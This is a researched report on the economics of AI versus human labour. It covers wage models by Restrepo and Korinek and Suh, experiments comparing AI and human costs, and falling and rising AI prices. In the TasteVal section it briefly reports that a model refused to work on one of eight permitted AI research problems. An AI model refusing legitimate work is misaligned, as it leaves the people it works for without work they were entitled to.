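### Restrepo's model of unlimited computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens to wages if computing becomes abundant. He assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of valuable work, using a finite amount of computing for each, and that the world's computing grows without limit. He includes physical work by counting energy along with computing, and therapy and nursing by assuming that enough extra computing can make up for the missing human touch.

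He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, and supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, but not without more bottleneck work. In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and some supplementary work may be done only by people.

Restrepo explains why AI and people would not keep specialising in different tasks, the way the doctor and the AI did. If only people did some bottleneck task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and this would hold back growth. AI therefore takes on that task as well. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

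People who compete with AI then earn

wage = *P* × *q*

where *q* is the computing needed to do an hour of their work and *P* is what a unit of computing adds to output. The doctor's pay follows the same rule once clinics use AI, with *q* equal to a fifth of a unit. People who do supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than this, since otherwise firms would automate it. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. That overstates his result, which is that some supplementary work may stay human. He mentions as a possibility that this could include much of today's work.

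In the doctor's example, *P* fell almost to nothing because more and more chips went to a few uses. In Restrepo's model, *P* settles at a positive level because more computing expands the output of everything at once. Better software doesn't necessarily reduce wages either. If it halves the computing that every task needs, *q* halves, but each unit of computing produces twice as much, so *P* doubles. Workers lose when the computing needed for their tasks falls relative to that needed for other tasks.

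Restrepo even finds that total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their work must be worth at least as much in the AI economy. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them. That is Barnett's case, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both. His comparison economy also has no computing at all, so the result does not guarantee today's wages.

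Labour's share of income goes to zero in any case, because output grows with computing power and wages don't. If wages stayed the same while output grew a hundredfold, a labour share of 60% would fall to 0.6%. Workers would be no poorer, but nearly all income would go to the owners of computing power.

### When wages collapse

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a harsher result for workers in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by the computing they require and assume that machines take over the least demanding tasks first. Automation raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Wages keep rising only if society builds new machines fast enough to keep human labour scarce.

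| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly and the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

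A collapse here means that a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work. In one of their illustrations, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, wages fall by about 85%, and the fall begins when machines can do roughly 83% of tasks. Most of the fall in wages can therefore happen while there are still tasks that only people can do.

This conflicts less with Restrepo's result than it seems to. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation. Workers lose the extra pay they gained while machines could do only some tasks. Restrepo's workers also lose such a premium when AI learns the last of their tasks, but he compares their final wage with what they earned before they gained it.

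Adding a resource in fixed supply to the model makes the outlook for wages worse. If 10% of output goes to such a resource, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Automating research has the opposite effect and can restart wage growth after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two, so their model doesn't show which effect is stronger. They also consider reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Holding back enough automation would keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could have produced.

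### How fast computing can expand

None of these arguments depends on AI being worse than people. They differ mainly on how fast computing can expand and whether land, energy and other capital can keep up.

| Source | Supply of computing | Other resources | Wages once AI can do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Limits specific to computing may keep it scarce | Enough left for people, by law if necessary | Possibly high and rising |
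| Restrepo | Grows without limit | No other limits in the main model | Settle at the value of the computing that people save |
| Korinek and Suh, basic model | Grows with investment, like other capital | No fixed limits | Fall to what an equivalent machine earns |
| Barnett | Grows faster than other capital | Land and energy eventually run short | Probably fall below subsistence in the long run |

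Scarce computing power can protect wages for a while. Korinek and Suh consider a case where AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks but there are too few chips to run it. At first, people keep doing the work and chips earn very high returns. Those returns attract investment, and wages fall as new chips replace people. Once people have left those tasks altogether, wages start to rise again if other tasks remain for them. Korinek and Suh say the shortage may last a long time, but they don't expect it to be permanent because people can build more chips.

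The speed at which computing expands also affects how much warning workers get. In Restrepo's model, wages change gradually if a shortage of computing is delaying automation. If computing is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, wages can drop as soon as it arrives. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) count this analysis among the paper's important extensions.

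The theory therefore gives good reason to expect that some people will still find work at some wage after AI has overtaken them. It does not support the view that AI will stay inferior, because it assumes that AI can do everything people do. It also shows that human labour can stay cheaper than AI without doing workers much good. In the last row of the doctor's table, she is still cheaper than AI only if she accepts less than $2 an hour.

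## Experiments that compare the cost of AI and human work

Several research groups have given the same tasks to AI and to people and compared the costs. AI cost anywhere from less than a hundredth as much as a person to 40 times as much. Much of this variation comes from how good the work had to be and whether the comparison included the cost of checking it.

### Reading an hourly rate from METR's data

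METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but they don't measure the cost of the work. In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord pointed out that models had become about 4,000 times larger over seven years and that agents generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If the cost of a task grows faster than its length, frontier agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons get longer.

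Ord, a philosopher, defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If an agent costs $26 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

Ord estimated each model's lowest hourly rate from a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He could not use METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps running a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. The chart shows how each model's time horizon grows as spending per task increases. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly rate lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and the lines for lower rates are further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line with this slope that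 just touches the curve. The point of contact, which he calls the sweet spot, gives the model's lowest hourly rate. Past that point, doubling the time horizon more than doubles the cost.

| Worker | Lower rate per hour | Rate per hour on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | About the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its curve flattens |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
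| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 90-minute tasks |

At $350 an hour, one attempt by o3 at a 90-minute task costs $525. Since about half the attempts fail, a success costs about $1,050 if attempts are independent, compared with $180 for the engineer.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, even at their sweet spots. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use will fall further behind METR's trend. He acknowledged that the chart covers only a few models, and that he neither fitted a trend nor plotted hourly cost against release date. The most expensive figures in the table are for OpenAI's reasoning models, whose prices METR had estimated from those of an older model, o1, so their true rates could be several times lower.

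### Redwood's reply

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes the claim that AI's costs are rising faster than its ability. It finds that the ratio of AI to human cost at each model's 50% horizon has not risen, and that the longer tasks models solve are no more expensive, relative to human wages, than the shorter ones. It also finds that time horizons still double about every three months when an agent may spend only 1/32 of what a person would cost ($7.50 for a two-hour task at $120 an hour).

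The results under a spending limit are the best evidence in this dispute. If longer horizons came mainly from higher spending, they should have grown much more slowly under a tight budget. Ord's correlation is weaker evidence because it compares a few models at one point in time and depends on uncertain prices.

Still, comparing costs on solved tasks leaves out the money spent on failures, which become more common as tasks get longer. Both analyses also rely on tasks that a program can score, so neither includes the cost of a person checking the work. Ord wrote his essay before the reply and doesn't respond to it, though plotting hourly cost against release date was one of the checks he wanted from METR.

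The two findings are compatible if Ord's applies only to models pushed to the limit of their ability. Running a model that way is expensive, but a later model can often do the same work for much less.

### Why long tasks can become very expensive

Another argument for the cost claim depends on reliability. In an earlier analysis of METR's data, Ord suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing in each stretch of a task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* hours succeeds with probability

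*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The human cost grows linearly with *t*, while the expected number of attempts grows exponentially. Suppose the horizon is five hours, a person earns $120 an hour, and the model costs $20 in fees and $12 in checking per hour of task length.

| Task length | Chance of success | AI cost per accepted result | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | $37 | $120 |
| 5 hours | 50% | $320 | $600 |
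| 10 hours | 25% | $1,280 | $1,200 |
| 20 hours | 6% | $10,240 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $327,680 | $4,800 |

The human becomes cheaper at about nine and a half hours. On these assumptions, making the model free would move that point to nearly 17 hours, while making it reliable enough to double its horizon would move it further, to 19.

An employer would lose less than the last row shows, because nobody would pay for 256 attempts at a week's work. Someone who tries the agent once and then gives the job to a person spends at most $6,080, about 27% more than the person alone would cost. Splitting the job would often be better. Eight five-hour pieces, each checked before the next begins, would cost $2,560 plus the time spent on handovers. This works for a program made of separate parts, but less well for a design in which every decision depends on the others.

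The formula also assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake. An agent that corrects its errors will do better on long tasks than the table suggests. The break-even length is proportional to the horizon, so it doubles whenever the horizon does, if the other costs stay the same. The drop in reliability on longer tasks is therefore a good reason to expect people to be cheaper for long, indivisible jobs at a given date, but it doesn't show that they will stay cheaper.

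### The cost of one test over time

ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles, shows how quickly a cost disadvantage can disappear. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A program marks the answers, so checking them costs almost nothing.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles in a test from the organisation ARC Prize, at an estimated cost of about $20 a puzzle. A second run used 172 times as much computing and solved 87.5%. ARC Prize said it had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, so even the cheaper run cost about four times as much as a person. ARC Prize later raised its estimate for that run to about $200 a puzzle, which would make it about 40 times as expensive as a person.

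In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, about a tenth of the human price. The cost per solved puzzle (cost divided by success rate) fell fiftyfold, from about $26 for the o3 preview to $0.53 for Gemini, using the lower estimate of o3's cost. Using the higher estimate, it fell five-hundredfold.

Within two years of the o3 result, AI could solve these puzzles more cheaply than people. But the fall in cost may be unusually large. ARC-AGI-1 was a well-known benchmark, so developers had good reason to train models on similar puzzles, and few office jobs have thousands of short practice problems with a single correct answer.

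### Professional tasks with and without review

OpenAI's *GDPval* is closer to ordinary office work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The work includes legal documents, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and customer support conversations. Patwardhan and colleagues compared the cost of AI and human work on 220 of these tasks. They estimated the human cost from the median US wage for the occupation and the time each task takes, which averaged 404 minutes. Experts then compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which. First-time reviews took 109 minutes on average.

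The table shows how many times faster and cheaper the models were than an unaided professional. In the columns marked "one try", an expert reviews a single attempt and does the task by hand unless the model's version is better than the professional's. A figure below 1 means using the model was slower or more expensive.

| Model | Win rate | Speed, no review | Speed, one try | Cost saving, no review | Cost saving, one try |
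|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

The better models saved less without review because they cost more to run, but they saved more with review included because the expert had to redo less work.

A review cost about 24% as much as the professional's work, so trying a model once saves money only if it wins more than about 24% of the time. GPT-4o's win rate was well below that. Even a perfect model would still cost about a quarter as much as the professional if every piece of work needed a review. A 70% win rate would cut costs by a factor of about 1.9.

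Skipping the review is risky. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is less than 2% of all its work, but using the work unreviewed saves only about $360 a task. If each catastrophe cost around $20,000, that would wipe out the saving, even without counting the much larger number of results that were merely bad. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of their comparison.

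They also underrate the models in one respect, by assuming that a second attempt is no better than the first. A professional who sees what went wrong can write better instructions, and reviews get quicker with practice.

The cost figures date from 2025. More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models using its own adaptation of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on version 2.1 of that test with 1,866 points, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. The points are Elo ratings, which rank models by how often they beat one another. They don't measure how often an employer would prefer a model's work to a professional's, so they can't replace the win rates in the cost calculation.

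Newer models don't always do better on it. On version 2 of the same test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means Sol's work would beat Astra's about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. A model that takes fewer turns may still be better value if its fees are low enough.

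*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on a set of smaller jobs. The workers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while an agent running on GPT-4o cost $0.94 and one running on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39. Agents also took 88% less time, and the figure was nearly the same for only the tasks that both completed. At $2.39 an attempt, an agent that succeeded about 10% of the time would match the human price, if attempts were independent and checking were free. But according to the paper, the savings depend on agents reaching the necessary quality, and people may still have to verify the work.

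### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include animations, product designs, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, or about $22 an hour. The median cost was $200.

An AI's work passed only if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and it met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. Three evaluators judged each result by majority vote. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced passing work for 2.5% of projects. The rate was 2.1% for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1.7% for GPT-5.

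These scores are far below *GDPval* scores from the same period, partly because the jobs are longer and rely much more on images, sound and three-dimensional models. Evaluators called 46% of the AI's submissions poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and found corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, writing and web data collection.

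The agents also tended to succeed on cheaper projects. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. Someone who had given it every project would have saved an average of about $7 per project, before paying for the attempts and for checking the work.

Checking is much cheaper here than in *GDPval*. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, or about $4 at the freelancers' rate, so using the AI might have saved money even at a 2.5% success rate, if each attempt cost less than $3. But the evaluators could compare the AI's work with the freelancer's finished version. A client who uses an AI instead of a freelancer would have no such version and would probably need longer to check the work.

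Mazeika and colleagues also measure autoflation, the amount by which AI reduces the cost of completing the whole set of projects. For each project, they count the cost of the cheapest acceptable result, whether from a person or an AI. A real buyer who didn't know in advance which AI would succeed would also have to pay for failed attempts, so autoflation is an upper estimate of the saving. Even so, it was close to zero in 2025.

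The 2.5% result comes from the agents of autumn 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed. It shows that low fees did not make AI a substitute for freelancers on most of these projects at that time, but it doesn't support a forecast that AI will remain unable to complete them.

### Research tasks

AI has done much better against highly paid researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a language model. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Each participant, human or model, designed experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each run could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

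The study measures how much computing a participant needs to reach a given score. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that takes an expert 40, it is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, including chips at $2.50 an hour. The human runs cost $9,123, with salaries at $119 an hour, or about 32 times as much.

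The comparison was strict on the AI in using the best human attempt at each problem. At least two experts tried each one, so paying for the best attempt would have cost $18,000 or more. But Jaffe and Sherburn favoured the AI when Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems. They treated the refusal as missing data, whereas an employer would have had to find someone else to do the work.

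They also tested the effect of extra spending by making an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. This raised the total cost by 53% and the model's efficiency by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no gain at all. The longer-thinking Opus 5.0 cost 42% more to run than Opus 5.5 and did about as well. This fits the narrower reading of Ord's argument, in which extra spending on one model brings diminishing returns while its successor offers the same ability at a lower price.

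METR (2026) found a much smaller advantage on a problem that people had already worked on for a long time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let AI agents try to improve on a record from March 2026.

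For such problems, METR proposes measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. The agents in the speedrun had expenditure horizons between $0 and about $3,000.

According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 improved the speedrun by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, with budgets of up to $10,000. METR estimates that people could have achieved the larger gain for about $3,750. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. These sums are small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort already spent on the speedrun.

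An employer should usually switch from the agent to people before reaching the expenditure horizon, because the decision depends on how much the next dollar spent on the agent will improve the result, not on how much the agent has improved it so far. Once the agent's next 1% improvement would cost more than $2,500, a person can provide it for less. METR uses that switching point to calculate the cost saving, which can be much smaller than the expenditure horizon.

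The human estimate is very uncertain, and a different wage would change the horizon. METR's setup was also wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR thinks a more efficient setup wouldn't change the horizons much, because the agents stopped producing useful ideas.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Jaffe and Sherburn used new problems, where good standard methods can bring large gains, while the speedrun's volunteers had already found most of those gains. The studies also tested different models. On *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 was only 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, so the AI's clear advantage there comes from a later model that METR did not test.

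### Costs that the experiments leave out

Most of these tests give the AI a clear goal and all the information it needs. To see how much that helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the AI on four of their problems, and Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few problems, and the experts, unlike the AI, had been allowed to see the scoring method. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 also did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. In a company, a manager may have to spend an hour writing the kind of instructions that a benchmark already includes.

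*GDPval* leaves out physical work and tasks that require company software or conversations with colleagues. The *Remote Labor Index* excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. People may keep a cost advantage in such work even if AI becomes cheaper at everything in the tests.

The cost of supervision is easy to overlook because researchers often do it themselves. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent carried out a research project over about ten weeks, using roughly 2,400 hours of chip time. On days when the agent was active, a researcher also spent one to two hours watching for problems. If the agent was active every working day, that adds up to 50 to 100 hours. At the rates used in *TasteVal*, the supervision would cost between $6,000 and $12,000, compared with about $6,000 for the chips. The paper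 includes no claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

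## Market prices and company spending

Each of these experiments measured costs at the prices of its time. Since then, reaching a given test score has become several times cheaper every year, while running the best available model has become more expensive. People tend to cite the falling cost if they expect AI to undercut human labour, and the rising cost if they expect it to stay too expensive.

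*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to show how the best result can become more expensive even as the price of inference falls. Suppose the price of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference. The best result then costs ten times as much as before, while the old score costs a tenth of what it did.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

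To measure the first trend, Gundlach and colleagues collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems to fix. They then fitted the equation

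log(price of the run) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *d* × log(*s* / (1 − *s*))

where *t* is the date in years and *s* is the model's score as a fraction. For models with the same score, *b* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price. A *b* of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, every year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

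The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold on the mathematics. On software it fell 4.7-fold, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%. The evidence is weakest for software, the area where employers spend heavily on AI.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of falling prices. Anyone can download an open-weight model and rent it out, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of open-weight models with a given score on science tests fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves roughly 3.2 for better software and training methods. Chips may now be contributing slightly more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that new AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023,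 while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected about 27%. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found an even faster fall in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question when it answered 81% of GPQA Diamond correctly. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. By comparison, the price of computing fell 1.5-fold a year from 1940 to 2001.

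The price of an AI ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older. On average, it drops by 66% a quarter (equivalent to a 75-fold fall per year) just after a model first reaches a score, and by 32% a quarter (equivalent to a fivefold fall per year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, that the first developer to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors catch up, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the early fall comes from lower profit margins, which can shrink only so far.

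Some older and more dramatic figures deserve less weight. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the price of matching a past model's test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Those figures tracked the price per token, so they didn't account for the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI has since said the figures were also unusually vulnerable to developers training on the tests.

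### The average price of AI

Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall in price applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, which few buyers do. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) instead estimates how prices have changed across the whole market, as a statistical agency would for computers. He estimates each model's ability from its scores on 64 benchmarks, then compares the prices of equally able models sold in different months.

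Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold, far less than 13-fold. Other ways of handling errors in the ability scores, and leaving out six benchmarks that developers may have trained on, give estimates from 29% to 59% a year.

Developers rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale. The price of existing models fell only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on offer rose slightly. Buyers got more for their money because new models were better than old ones at a similar price. One exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% (Willison, 2026, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*).

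The fall was uneven, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data. From January to July 2026 the index showed no fall, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include a drop of 17%. A seven-month pause is too short to show that the trend has ended, but it is a reason not to be very confident that the 2025 rate will continue.

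Zhu's average counts a little-used expensive model as much as a popular cheap one. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, weighting by use increased the estimated fall in price from 86% to 95% a year. At least some buyers were therefore moving to better-value models, so the price users pay has probably fallen faster than Zhu's average but more slowly than the price of Emberson and Roodman's cheapest option.

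### Why the best models cost more to run

The cost of setting a new record on the same three benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Spending mattered most on the science questions, where about half of the measured progress came with more expensive runs. On mathematics and software, the best models improved only 12% to 14% faster than they would have at constant cost, so higher spending is a poor explanation for most of the progress in software.

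A small gain in ability can be very expensive. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* gave GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points on the company's general index, one point below Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost. Luna scored 51, nine points below Fable 5, and cost about 80% less per task than Sol, or roughly a fifteenth as much as Fable 5. After OpenAI's price cut three weeks later, Luna cost about a seventy-fifth as much as Fable 5, if the other costs stayed the same.

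Comparing wages with the price of the best model is therefore misleading unless the job needs that model. A fairer comparison uses the cheapest model that can do the work, which for routine jobs may not be an advanced one.

AI bills also rise because people give AI bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this cause from spending more on the same job. If human labour costs $120 an hour, a $50 run that does eight hours of human work is as good value as a $5 run that does 48 minutes of it.

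AI agents can waste a lot of money on long jobs when they fail. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test in which agents do long computer tasks by typing commands, found that every model spent at least 83% of its budget on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. Including the money spent on failed tasks, each solved task cost $838, about as much as seven hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. That was the highest cost per solved task of any model tested, and the lowest was $19, for Hunyuan hy4.

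A user who knew in advance which tasks Astra would fail could get the rest done for $101 each. Without that knowledge, the user could set a spending limit for each task and stop any run that reaches it. This would cut off a few slow runs that would have succeeded, but it would probably save money overall because failed runs cost so much more than successful ones.

### A withdrawn result about the price of finished work

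Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which matters more to an employer than the price per token. He has withdrawn the finding, reported in the first version of his paper, that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use was rising faster than token prices were falling. That finding would have been good evidence for the cost claim. The revised paper gives three estimates, all ending in July 2026.

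| Start of the series | Estimated change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The estimates differ in their averaging methods, their starting dates and even whether they show the price rising or falling. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model uses per task only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month, so the series can't show whether a model's token use changed over time.

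Gundlach and colleagues, and also Emberson and Roodman, do count the tokens used, and they find that prices have fallen steeply. But they use test questions with known answers and look mainly at the best-value models. Nobody has yet measured how the average price of completed office work has changed.

### How long a cost disadvantage lasts

Toby Ord, whose estimates of agents' hourly rates appear above, also argues that inference costs will remain a burden. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord thinks this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of that reasoning recurs every time the model runs.

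In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are often expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. Ord analysed only models that were among the best when they came out, so his data could not show how cheap the same abilities later became. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year.

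AI developers can lower the price of a given task by training a small model to imitate a large one, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips with better software. Epoch AI estimates very roughly, from examples like FrontierMath, that the price falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year overall. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complicated economic model charged $50,000 for the job, a 10-fold yearly fall would bring the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Within ten months, the AI would be cheaper than a human developer who charges $8,000 for the same work.

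In general, if AI costs *R* times as much as a person and its cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the two cost the same after

ln(*R*) / ln(*f*) years

provided that wages stay the same. The table applies this to the different price trends.

| Yearly fall in the cost of AI | If AI costs 10 times as much as a person | If AI costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Emberson and Roodman) | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
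| 5-fold (lower end of Epoch AI's range) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's average price per token) | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |
| 1.5-fold (better chips alone) | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a hundredfold disadvantage would disappear in less than 12 years. Anyone who claims that people will stay cheaper for a decade or two would therefore have to explain why the fall in prices will slow down a lot, or why the main cost will be something other than model fees.

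Epoch AI gives some reasons why the fall in AI prices might slow. Models below a certain size probably can't work well as agents, however developers train them. Small models that imitate large ones also tend to be more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so their scores may overstate what they offer for their price. Each of these problems would affect complicated jobs more than simple ones.

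The formula covers only fees. For the $240 task in the first section, an hour of checking per attempt would cost as much as having a human do the task, so the AI would not be cheaper even if tokens were free.

### Forces that could raise prices

Fees for AI software rose by 20% to 37% in a year, according to *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’*, a Fortune article (Rogelberg, 2026). The article also quotes Keith Lee, a finance professor, who says that flat-rate subscriptions may not cover the cost of serving heavy users. If he is right, some people are comparing wages with AI prices that are too low to last.

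Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital spending by five companies that build data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. The companies will eventually want to earn that money back, perhaps through higher prices.

Shortages could have the same effect. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned that a computing shortage was likely if demand kept growing, especially for agents that work through long documents and histories. It expected frontier models to get more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Because efficiency is improving so fast, those smaller models would not necessarily be less capable than the ones users had before.

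A one-off rise in AI prices would delay their fall more than reverse it. If the cost of a given ability falls fivefold a year, tripling all prices would undo only about eight months of that decline.

Forecasts by the analyst firm Gartner show the same two trends as the benchmark data. According to Rogelberg, Gartner expects the cost of inference for a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to fall by more than 90% in four years, or about 1.8-fold a year. This forecast is for a model of fixed size, so it leaves out the savings from using a smaller model that can do the same work. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports that Gartner also expects the inference cost of a business process run by agents to grow more than fivefold by 2028, because an agent sends a model many requests to finish one task.

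### Companies that spend more on AI than on staff

Much of the popular case for the cost claim comes from a few remarks by executives in the spring of 2026. The best known appeared in Axios, where Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, said that computing for a team at the company costs more than its staff.

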